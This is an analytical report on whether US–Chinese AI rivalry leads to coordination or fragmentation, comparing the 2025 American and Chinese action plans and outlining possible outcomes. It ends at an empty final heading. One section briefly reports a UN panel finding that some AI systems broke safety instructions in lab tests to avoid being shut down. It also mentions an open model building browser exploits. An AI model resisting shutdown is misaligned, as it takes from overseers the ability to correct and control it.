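# Will US–Chinese competition in AI lead to international coordination or lasting fragmentation?

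## What counts as coordination and what counts as fragmentation

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's leading general-purpose AI systems. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength, and in July 2025 they published rival plans for it within three days of each other. Other countries now have to decide whose chips to buy, whose models to run and whose meetings to attend. The rivalry may push states towards coordination, meaning that they adjust their conduct on AI to one another, or it may lead to lasting fragmentation, meaning that AI rules, supply chains, research or institutions divide into separate and incompatible groups. Both terms are used broadly. Coordination can refer to ministers signing a joint statement or inspectors counting missiles, and fragmentation can refer to a ban on chip sales or simply to too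 many conferences.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, but the gap between their finished models is much narrower. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that, in 2025, the United States had 75% of the processing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, counted chips by the country they end up in and put the American share since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. China's strongest models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the strongest American ones are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first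 matched each open-weight model's score. By this measure, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, up from 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. The lag varies by task. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity for the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger than any of these figures.

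### Why rivals would coordinate, and why they hold back

One reason to coordinate is that AI accidents and misuse cross borders. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the security patches for the Firefox browser before they had reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model worked backwards from the patches to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Criminals in any country can download such a model, and its developer cannot withdraw it. Harm can also occur without criminals. The United Nations panel reports that nobody has a reliable method for keeping highly autonomous AI systems under control, and that some systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. A government that solved this problem at home would still be exposed to a failure abroad.

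A second, more commercial motive for coordination is to avoid incompatible rules. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, warns that differing national rules raise the cost of compliance and weaken governance. A third, military motive is to prevent a nuclear launch that neither leader ordered, which would benefit neither country however bad relations become. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

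Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare these motives with the reasons for holding back. One reason is that safety research often makes a model more useful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, did both, so a country that shares such a technique may be giving its rival a better product. Secrecy is another obstacle, since testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon draws on knowledge that governments guard. Joint work also gives a hostile partner chances to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

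Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, thinks enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present, and that the race itself is blocking the institutions that could deal with shared risks. Bucknall and colleagues are more hopeful because they argue that the danger of cooperating varies with the subject. They think research on verification methods and shared protocols gives away comparatively little. If they are right, the prospects for cooperation depend on what the rivals would work on together and how closely.

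### Five levels of coordination

The five levels of coordination below range from least to most demanding, based on how much a state gives up and how far others can check that it has done so.

1. *Talking.* Governments meet and state their views. The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum works this way. It discusses issues that cut across the internet, but it has no mandate to consolidate principles, let alone to negotiate agreements.
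2. *Exchanging information.* One government tells another something useful that it did not know. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.
3. *Common tests or standards.* States measure or regulate something by the same yardstick. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, sets minimum standards of protection for its members.
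4. *Reciprocal restraint.* Each state gives up something it could otherwise do, on condition that the others do the same. In 1947 nineteen countries negotiated a 26% cut in their tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.
5. *Verified limits.* States accept a limit and a means of checking it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990. In between came the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site.

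Talk alone changes nobody's conduct, so it is the lowest level of the scale. States don't have to move through the levels in order. Washington shared the nuclear locks because it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and it asked for no restraint in return. Bucknall and colleagues use the terms differently, keeping "coordination" for shared views and parallel action and calling the whole range "cooperation".

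Governments can announce a higher level of coordination than they practise. The nuclear pledge of November 2024 is reciprocal restraint at most, since neither country can inspect the other's command systems. Verification is hard to obtain because states must open themselves to inspection by a rival, though a treaty can limit what the rival sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolution, or insist on supplying its own aircraft.

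### Four kinds of fragmentation

Supply chains fragment when one group of countries cannot or will not buy the other's chips, minerals or models. AI is unusually vulnerable to this because single companies dominate several steps in its production. The United Nations panel's examples include ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chips and Nvidia in the United States for chip design, each with 80% or more of its world market. A government with authority over one of these companies can cut off a rival with export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending a technology to named countries, companies or users.

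Rules are fragmented when a product that complies with one country's law cannot comply with another's. Differences alone do not amount to fragmentation, because a company can often meet two sets of requirements by following the stricter. Some governments may not want to harmonise their rules. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, compares jurisdictions partly by whether they consider global harmonisation desirable, and on whose terms.

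Fragmentation in research means that scientists on the two sides stop publishing together and building on each other's work. Fragmentation in institutional membership means that states sort themselves into organisations with few members in common, which depends partly on whom each organisation admits. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, codes fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments by whom they admit and what they are for. Several of the Western-led ones concentrate on rights and safety and admit states that share certain values, while China's proposed organisation would concentrate on development and admit any sovereign state. The coding rests on founding documents, so it shows what the founders intended but not which states would join.

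A world can fragment in one of these ways while it coordinates in another. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but Bucknall and colleagues found American and Chinese researchers working together more than those of any other pair of countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both coordination and fragmentation within less than four weeks in the summer of 2026. In late June, Washington hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its coalition for securing the supply of chips and minerals, which grew to 24 signatories. In early July, all 193 member states of the United Nations joined a dialogue on AI in Geneva. Later that month, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's organisation in Shanghai. Fragmentation went further than coordination that summer, because the Geneva meeting was only talk,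 the lowest of the five levels, while the coalition in Washington was arranging who would supply whom.

### One institution or many

Dozens of international bodies now deal with AI, and none has authority over the rest. Political scientists call this a regime complex. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term and defined it as a set of partially overlapping, non-hierarchical institutions that govern one issue.

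Their case was the ownership of seeds and plant genes. For centuries nobody owned them. Then biotechnology raised their value, companies wanted patents on improved plants, and countries rich in wild species wanted control of the raw material. Five clusters of agreements each covered part of the matter, and a decision in one did not bind the others. The agreements included a convention on plant breeders' rights, the TRIPS agreement and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

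Raustiala and Victor expected four things of such a complex. Rules already in force would constrain the new ones. Governments would choose whichever forum favoured them, which is known as forum shopping. Contradictions would appear where two sets of rules met. And negotiators, unable to rewrite everything at once, would agree on broad wording and work out its meaning in practice. Despite the overlap of institutions, most governments had accepted by the late 1990s that plant genes could be property, but they were still fighting over who should share in the profits.

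*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines that question through the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. Two considerations favour a single central body. The first is that a single strong institution carries authority. The World Trade Organization has so much that drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The second is that countries spend less to take part in one institution than in several. This matters most for poor countries, which cannot send experts to every meeting. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

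One argument against centralisation is that it is slow. The tariff talks of 1947 took eight months with nineteen countries, the round that began in 1986 took 91 months with 125 parties, and AI changes much faster than tariffs do. A central body can also be brittle, because its failure takes everything down at once, and a weak one may block better attempts. It also has to trade breadth against depth, because strict rules drive powerful states away and rules mild enough to keep them achieve little. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

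Other effects of having separate institutions can be good or bad. Forum shopping let campaigners leave a deadlocked negotiation and obtain a treaty against landmines, but it also let rich countries move intellectual property talks out of a United Nations forum where poor countries had more say. Separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. They can also work against each other for decades, as when the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues conclude that whether centralisation is better than fragmentation depends on how the central institution is designed, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

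Most later writers favour having many bodies with better connections between them. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) think strengthening the existing weak regime complex is the most desirable and realistic course, because AI is so central to competition between states. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) argues for a distributed "network of networks", on the ground that no single government or body has the capacity to manage the technology alone. The burden on poorer countries remains a real objection to this view. Regional forums may weaken this objection. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes groupings that represent 62% of the world economy and adapt shared safety aims to local needs.

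All of this assumes that the institutions are working on a common problem. Cihon and colleagues use *fragmentation* to mean only a patchwork of bodies with different members and rules, which can still hold together if their memberships overlap. Two closed camps have no such overlap. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) takes this point furthest. It argues that the idea of a regime complex fits commercial AI reasonably well, with its standards bodies and ethics boards, but fails for military and strategic AI, where opposed security structures pursue incompatible aims and have too little contact to build trust. Redesigning institutions would not fix that. Cihon and colleagues had warned of something similar, that the problem might be geopolitical rather than structural.

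The Cold War counts against the strongest version of this argument. The American and Soviet militaries were deeply opposed, yet they still agreed on a limit and found a way to check it. Checking was easier for them because, unlike training an AI model, a large nuclear test sends out seismic waves that instruments in other countries can detect.

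## The two action plans of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Three days later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China released its Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. Mok (2025) points out in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* that the American plan is 28 pages long, while the Chinese one would fit on two or three. Most of the American plan covers what federal agencies should do at home, and only its last part concerns other countries. The whole Chinese plan is about international cooperation, because Beijing sets out its domestic AI strategy in other documents. A fair comparison would therefore set the Chinese plan against only the last part of the American one.

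### The American plan

The White House's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* starts from the premise that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Trump's preamble, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan has three pillars. The first aims to speed up innovation, largely by removing regulation. The second aims to build data centres, chip factories and the power supply they need. The third covers diplomacy and security. GovCIO's *One Year Later* gives the usual count of more than 90 federal actions, while the Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counted 103 recommendations. Three accompanying executive orders put some of the recommendations into effect.

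The third pillar begins with exports. Under the plan, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. After it selects from the proposals, the State Department and the government's export lenders help arrange sales that meet American security requirements. The packages are for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The reasoning is that countries unable to buy American systems will buy from rivals and come to depend on them. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, saw this as a marked change from the Biden administration, which had relied on restriction. In January 2025, that administration angered allies by proposing worldwide rules on access to computing power.

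The plan would keep export controls on adversaries and tighten them. It recommends extending them from whole chipmaking machines to the subsystems inside, and recommends that agencies explore chips that can confirm which country they are in. It calls for allies to adopt the same controls and not "backfill", meaning sell an adversary what American companies may not. If allies do, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. It also favours agreements among smaller groups of states over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

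This coordination reaches the fourth of the five levels, reciprocal restraint, because an ally that follows the American controls gives up sales it could otherwise make, and American companies give up the same sales. But its purpose is to keep technology from countries outside the alliance, so closer coordination among the allies divides the world's supply chains further.

The plan criticizes much of what international bodies have done on AI, but it does not recommend leaving them. It says too many efforts by the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others have promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct", or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends that the State and Commerce departments argue for American positions inside those bodies. The administration has made this harder for itself. *China’s Pivot on Global AI*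 (Basu, 2026) describes cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and, at the start of 2026, American withdrawal from the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

The plan relies on testing to manage risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would work with developers to find out whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan reasons that because America leads, the dangers in its models are likely to appear later in adversaries' models. CAISI would also check adversaries' systems for backdoors and Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and Washington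 would work with allies to spread the practice abroad. A year later, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan.

### The Chinese plan

ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that China's plan builds on an earlier proposal by President Xi Jinping. That proposal, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposed technological monopolies, "unilateral coercive measures" and "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". These phrases fit American chip controls, although the document named no country. It also supported talks within the United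 Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is milder than the 2023 document. It condemns no country's conduct and asks only that countries "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also leaves out two subjects that the earlier document covered, military AI and misuse by terrorists.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, voiced the complaints himself when he opened the conference. According to the Cyprus Mail (2025), he warned that a few states and firms might turn AI into an "exclusive game". The challenges he listed included a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on exchanges of talent, but he did not name the United States. He called global governance fragmented and asked for a framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation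 body on AI* (2025) reports that the risks he mentioned were hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), he also wanted AI to remain a tool under human control and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with the Global South. China did not publish the full speech, according to *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that had staff in the hall. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which the plan does not mention.

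The first three of the plan's thirteen points call for faster innovation and wider use of AI in fields such as manufacturing, health care and farming. Points 4 to 7 cover digital infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. Points 8 to 13 cover, in order, standards, use by governments, safety, the United Nations, help for developing countries, and the participation of companies and researchers. Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, interprets the plan as treating AI more as infrastructure for use across society than as a laboratory invention. The order of the points supports this reading, since safety comes tenth.

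The plan makes the United Nations the "main channel" for digital governance and calls on countries to support the early operation of the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue. It relies on three existing bodies for technical standards: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the ISO and IEC, which are outside the UN. It calls for cross-border open-source developer communities and shared technical documents, but limits the open flow of technology to what is "non-sensitive", which each government can interpret for itself. It also encourages "leading countries in AI" to help others with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, shared datasets, and platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments.

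Point 10 proposes risk assessments, rules that vary with the level of risk, a system for testing AI, sharing of information about threats, and emergency response. It also calls for more research on interpretability, the study of why a model produces what it does, and on ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Concordia AI saw this as strong support for international safety measures but was unsure what practical effect it would have. The plan was published in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and it named no ministry to carry it out.

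### Where the plans differ

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The United States and its allies, in small groups where possible | Governments, mainly through the United Nations, with standards bodies for technical matters |
| Who may join | Countries willing to join an American alliance | Any country, with companies, researchers and individuals taking part |
| What third countries get | Complete packages of American technology, for sale | Open-source software, training, joint laboratories and shared data |
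| What third countries must do | Meet American security requirements; allies should also follow American export controls or face penalties | Nothing enforceable |
| How to treat risk | A federal body tests models for threats to national security | Countries assess risks, share information and prepare for emergencies |

The American offer is narrower and more concrete than the Chinese one. A government that accepts it knows roughly what it would buy, which agencies would help to finance the deal, and what might happen if it sold restricted equipment to China. The Chinese plan contains no exclusions or threats, but it also gives no sums, dates or recipients. Its thirteen points list what "we" need to do, without defining "we" or naming China as the provider of anything.

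Neither government offers to accept a limit in exchange for one on its rival. The most demanding proposal open to both is China's suggestion that countries recognise each other's safety assessments, which would be a common test, the third of the five levels. It appears under the point about helping developing countries rather than the one about safety, so China may not have had the United States in mind.

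### Where they overlap

Both plans call for research on interpretability and for better ways of testing models. The American plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This research is meant to let the military and other agencies rely on AI when lives are at stake, whereas the Chinese plan's aim is safer AI in general. Neither government can share its findings freely, because the same findings could serve both aims.

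Incident response looks more promising. The American plan would add AI failures to the government's emergency procedures and set up a centre through which owners of critical infrastructure share information about threats to AI security. The Chinese plan calls for sharing information about safety threats and developing emergency response. The American measures are domestic, but a government that records AI failures at home has information it can share with another government, often without revealing how to build a better model. Such sharing would be the second level of coordination, as with the nuclear locks.

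The plans only partly agree on open models. Both governments encourage developers to release them, but the American plan describes open models as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and it calls for the leading ones to be based on American values. The plan will fall short of that goal if developers around the world build on Qwen, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Alibaba. There is a similar conflict over standards bodies, where both governments intend to work through the ITU but each wants its own approach to prevail.

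Mark Scott, one of six experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, suggests that the two countries could also cooperate on neutral technical standards, common datasets in public health and biotechnology, and lessons on powering data centres. The American plan offers little support for the last two. It describes scientific data as another contest, in which adversaries "have raced ahead of us", and mentions China's electricity grid as a reason to build faster. Scott's better argument is precedent, since both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a voluntary statement on AI safety, in 2023.

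### How commentators read the plans

American companies liked their government's plan. The White House collected their praise in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), in which Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, welcomed the removal of roadblocks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, told Defense One (2025) that the plan read like "a wish list from Silicon Valley". The dispute over the two plans together was mainly about what China meant by cooperation.

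Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* expected both plans to push the world towards rival blocs, with growing pressure on countries in the Global South to choose. It also warned of a vacuum in global governance because neither plan contains a credible mechanism for bridging differences. The American plan supports the first prediction because it proposes an alliance for buyers of American AI and penalties for allies who don't follow American policy. The warning about governance needs qualifying because the Chinese plan names a forum for talks, the United Nations' Global Dialogue. Still, the Dialogue can do little to bridge differences if Washington distrusts it, and Washington had just complained about the United Nations' work on AI.

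Several writers suspected that China was using the language of cooperation to conceal a larger aim. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council wrote that China was seeking to replace the present order, in which companies and civil society have a say alongside governments, with one "centered on state control". Mok called the plan a "charm offensive" and thought China wanted governments to set AI standards under the United Nations, with "little to no say from the private sector and civil society".

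The wording of the plan contradicts Mok's last phrase. Point 1 invites companies, research institutions, social organisations and individual citizens to take part, point 8 emphasises industry's role in writing standards, and the title of point 13 promises "an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". Mok also wrote that China had published the plan only in Chinese, but the foreign ministry's English version is dated 26 July. His claim about who would have authority is better supported. The plan offers companies and researchers dialogue, exchanges and platforms, but point 11 gives the central role to the United Nations, where states vote, and stresses respect for national sovereignty, so companies could take part without having any power to decide.

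Brookie's claim goes further than the text supports, since no point proposes to abolish or bypass an existing institution. His case therefore has to rest on China's record. Basu cites a Chinese-sponsored resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024, and a group of eighty countries and United Nations entities, chaired by China and Zambia, that promotes AI training for developing countries. Both efforts took place within the United Nations or alongside it, so they are evidence that China is gaining influence in the existing order, but only weak evidence that it intends to replace it. The new organisation that Li proposed might change this assessment, but Basu expects China to use it mainly to agree positions to take to the United Nations.

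At the other extreme, Dinic (2025), in *U.S. and Chinese AI Strategies*, took the Chinese offer largely at face value. He called it "no-strings-attached" and thought it would appeal to countries that care more about sovereignty than political alignment. The plan sets no political conditions, but such conditions usually come with contracts, and the plan is not a contract. Kenton Thibaut, also of the Atlantic Council, observes that Chinese all-in-one technology packages, such as Huawei's, often come with financial incentives and training that promotes China's approach to governing technology. Basu warns that a Chinese company's model might censor content wherever it runs.

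That last worry is weaker for open-weight models, which users can retrain. For example, Yao (2026) reports in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, published by a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, that Singapore's national AI programme adapted Qwen to Southeast Asian languages and a team in Uganda adapted it to 31 Ugandan languages. Yao also argues that Chinese projects should never require a partner to cut ties with another camp. This is advice to Beijing from a centre with an interest in the plan's success, and it doesn't show what Chinese contracts contain.

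Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, treats both documents as attempts to set the agenda more than as immediate policy. That is true of the Chinese plan but not of the American one, which assigns most of its recommendations to named agencies. The Chinese plan was effective at setting the agenda. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* concluded that it left Washington either to join in global governance or to look obstructive, and Beijing had achieved this without committing itself to any spending. China's sincerity is hard to judge from the plan's wording, and its actions afterwards are better evidence.

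### What the plans had led to by late 2026

- **American recommendations:** By 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center found, agencies had completed 7 of the 103 and partly carried out 54. Another 9 were in progress, and the public record did not allow a judgement on the remaining 33.
- **American exports:** The American AI Exports Program had received 78 applications, but by the same date the Commerce Department had not publicly named any priority packages.
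- **American testing:** CAISI had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.
- **China's new organisation:** The body that Li had proposed got its founding agreement in July 2026, only two months after Basu had written that developing countries had not backed it.
- **Chinese training and regional agreements:** A workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 brought together 38 people from 21 countries, Yao reports, and ministers from China and Southeast Asia agreed to promote a joint AI safety network.
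- **Further Chinese plans:** On 17 July 2026 China's economic planning agency and other departments issued an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). This time ministries put their names to it. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a second plan from the same day, on ethics.

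## The competing scenarios and the reasoning behind them

Analysts disagree about where this competition is heading, and five outcomes recur in their writing. The world could divide into two blocs, which are groups of states that align their AI technology, rules or diplomacy with one leading power. The United States and China could make a narrow agreement on shared dangers and keep competing over everything else. The United Nations could become the centre of a common order. Many overlapping bodies could persist, with middle powers (states that have significant influence on AI but lead neither bloc) mediating between them. One country could get so far ahead that it sets the terms. Some of these outcomes could happen together; for example, two blocs could still warn each other about accidents. Each outcome has implications that an outsider could check.

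| Scenario | What an observer should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Two blocs | Countries that buy one power's chips and models stop using the other's |
| Narrow bargain | The two governments exchange testing methods or accident warnings while chip controls stay in force |
| UN-centred order | Both powers accept an obligation that a United Nations body sets, such as reporting accidents |
| Patchwork with mediators | American and Chinese regulators both accept a safety certificate from a third country |
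| Decisive lead | By 2028 one country's best models are at least 12 months ahead of the other's |

### Two separate blocs

Just Security expected the two plans of 2025 to push the world this way. According to Al Majalla's *Three scenarios for a post-Trump world*, expectations for world order in general were the same for much of the past decade, when a "brawl between blocs" seemed likely to follow the American-led system.

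The main argument for this outcome is that joining a bloc is hard to undo. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a country that joins adopts the bloc's standards, rearranges its supply chains, rewrites its regulations to match and sends a political signal that it cannot easily take back. Leaving means going through all of this again. Tran uses this point to explain why governments delay choosing, but it also explains why their choice would last. The penalties threatened against allies in the American plan add outside pressure.

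However, neither power can yet do without the other. Emmie Hine, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, points out that China mines about 70% of the world's rare earths and processes 90%. In mid-2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China as part of a deal in which Beijing eased its limits on rare earth exports. The two countries' software is even more intertwined. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that an all-American or all-Chinese "stack", meaning chips, software and models from a single country, is a fantasy. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

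Ding's point about software is the more durable of the two. A country that depends on its rival for chips or minerals has a strong reason to look for substitutes, and Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* reports that Beijing is doing so, although Chinese companies still need some advanced American chips. If both countries find them, the mutual dependence that now holds the blocs together will disappear. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and a company in a country allied with the United States can run a Chinese one on American chips. So the supply of hardware could split in two long before the use of models does.

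### A narrow bargain on shared dangers

Other analysts expect, or at least recommend, that the two governments cooperate on a few extreme risks and otherwise keep competing. Just before the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that both countries would soon have models capable of serious cyberattacks and that neither could contain the misuse alone. He wanted them to start by comparing how they test models. They could discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts that work or any sensitive biological knowledge. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes much the same case, arguing that instability in one country can spread quickly to others.

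Supporters of coordination disagree about how much to ask for. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes the least. It calls for regular meetings at which technical officials share what they have learned, with no concessions on either side. It also describes two more ambitious proposals and rejects both for now. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It calls for Washington and Beijing to lead a group of countries that would limit both the size of training runs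 and dangerous research. On the five-level scale, the proposals run from exchanging information to verified limits.

The two governments want different things from the talks. Singer writes that their first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, failed for this reason. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted an end to export controls. Singer, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the safety talks. That protects the talks from the trade dispute, but it also rules out what Beijing most wanted from them.

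MacCarthy and Schonander answer that there is nothing to trade. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government reduces a risk out of self-interest. Their model is the 2024 nuclear pledge, which each president made without requiring the other to do the same. This approach is plausible for testing, where each side can learn from the other, but it works less well for open-weight models. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, yet anyone can download most of China's. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to make such models safer but would not press China to restrict them, so the risk Bessent named would largely remain.

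Another question is whether Chinese developers take the dangers seriously. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab, whose tests for extreme risks gave results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his own company's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, counters that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Together, these points suggest that American officials would find capable counterparts in China, but that most Chinese companies don't yet follow those counterparts' standards.

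### An order centred on the United Nations

The Chinese government favours this outcome, and so do some experts outside China. A mostly Chinese group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The report argues that because data and models cross borders, no country can escape the risks or contain them through its own regulation. It also argues that global rules need the consent of countries everywhere, which only the United Nations can gather, and it blames export controls for leaving less room for cooperation.

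It cites a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of urgency. The count comes from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects greater press interest. The argument that the risks cross borders is sound even without this figure, but it shows only that a common order would be useful.

A United Nations order can work only if the two countries that build the leading models obey it, and the General Assembly cannot compel them. Hine doubts that the Trump administration will agree to substantive global talks. China can offer its support more easily while no binding commitments are involved. Nuclear history suggests that a universal agreement can still emerge if the great powers negotiate first. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of a draft that Washington and Moscow had largely settled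 between them, and most of the world then joined. If AI followed that path, the United States and China would first have to reach a narrow bargain.

### A patchwork in which middle powers mediate

Most writers who accept a regime complex for AI want better connections between its parts but say less about who would make them. Tran proposes "technological swing states", countries with real technical capacity and close ties to both the United States and China, but without the power to impose rules on anyone else. Tran's theory, called structural brokerage, starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers. Methods meant to explain them sometimes give contradictory accounts of the same output. Regulators therefore have to judge the process around the model, such as who tested it, what records the developer kept and who answers for failures. Medicines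 regulators have long done the same, approving drugs based on trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

On this view, authority over AI passes to whoever runs tests and audits that others trust. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises. Because it belongs to neither side, a third country that deals with both could gain influence by certifying systems, translating one side's rules into the other's terms, or hosting the negotiation.

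Tran illustrates the theory with three countries:

- **South Korea delays.** It sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024 but relies on the United States as an ally. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.
- **Singapore aligns selectively.** It works with each power on separate tasks, and its governance framework, first issued in 2019, draws on international standards that companies from either side can meet.
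- **India reframes the debate.** As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion.

These cases show middle powers keeping their freedom of action, which falls short of mediation. South Korea bargained for its own factories, and its leverage came from memory chips, which have nothing to do with the opacity of AI models. India changed the language of a summit, but Tran doesn't show that the United States or China changed its conduct as a result. None of the three has certified a model to the satisfaction of both Washington and Beijing. Tran acknowledges that the study is not a full causal theory.

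The brokers also depend on the powers they mediate between. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke South Korea's waivers, which existed only at its discretion. A Singaporean auditor, meanwhile, can learn only as much about a model as its developer allows, so a certificate from Singapore may not do much to reassure Washington about a Chinese laboratory it distrusts. Brokerage should work best for ordinary commercial AI, where a company that wants to sell in both markets has a reason to give auditors the information they need.

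### A decisive lead for one side

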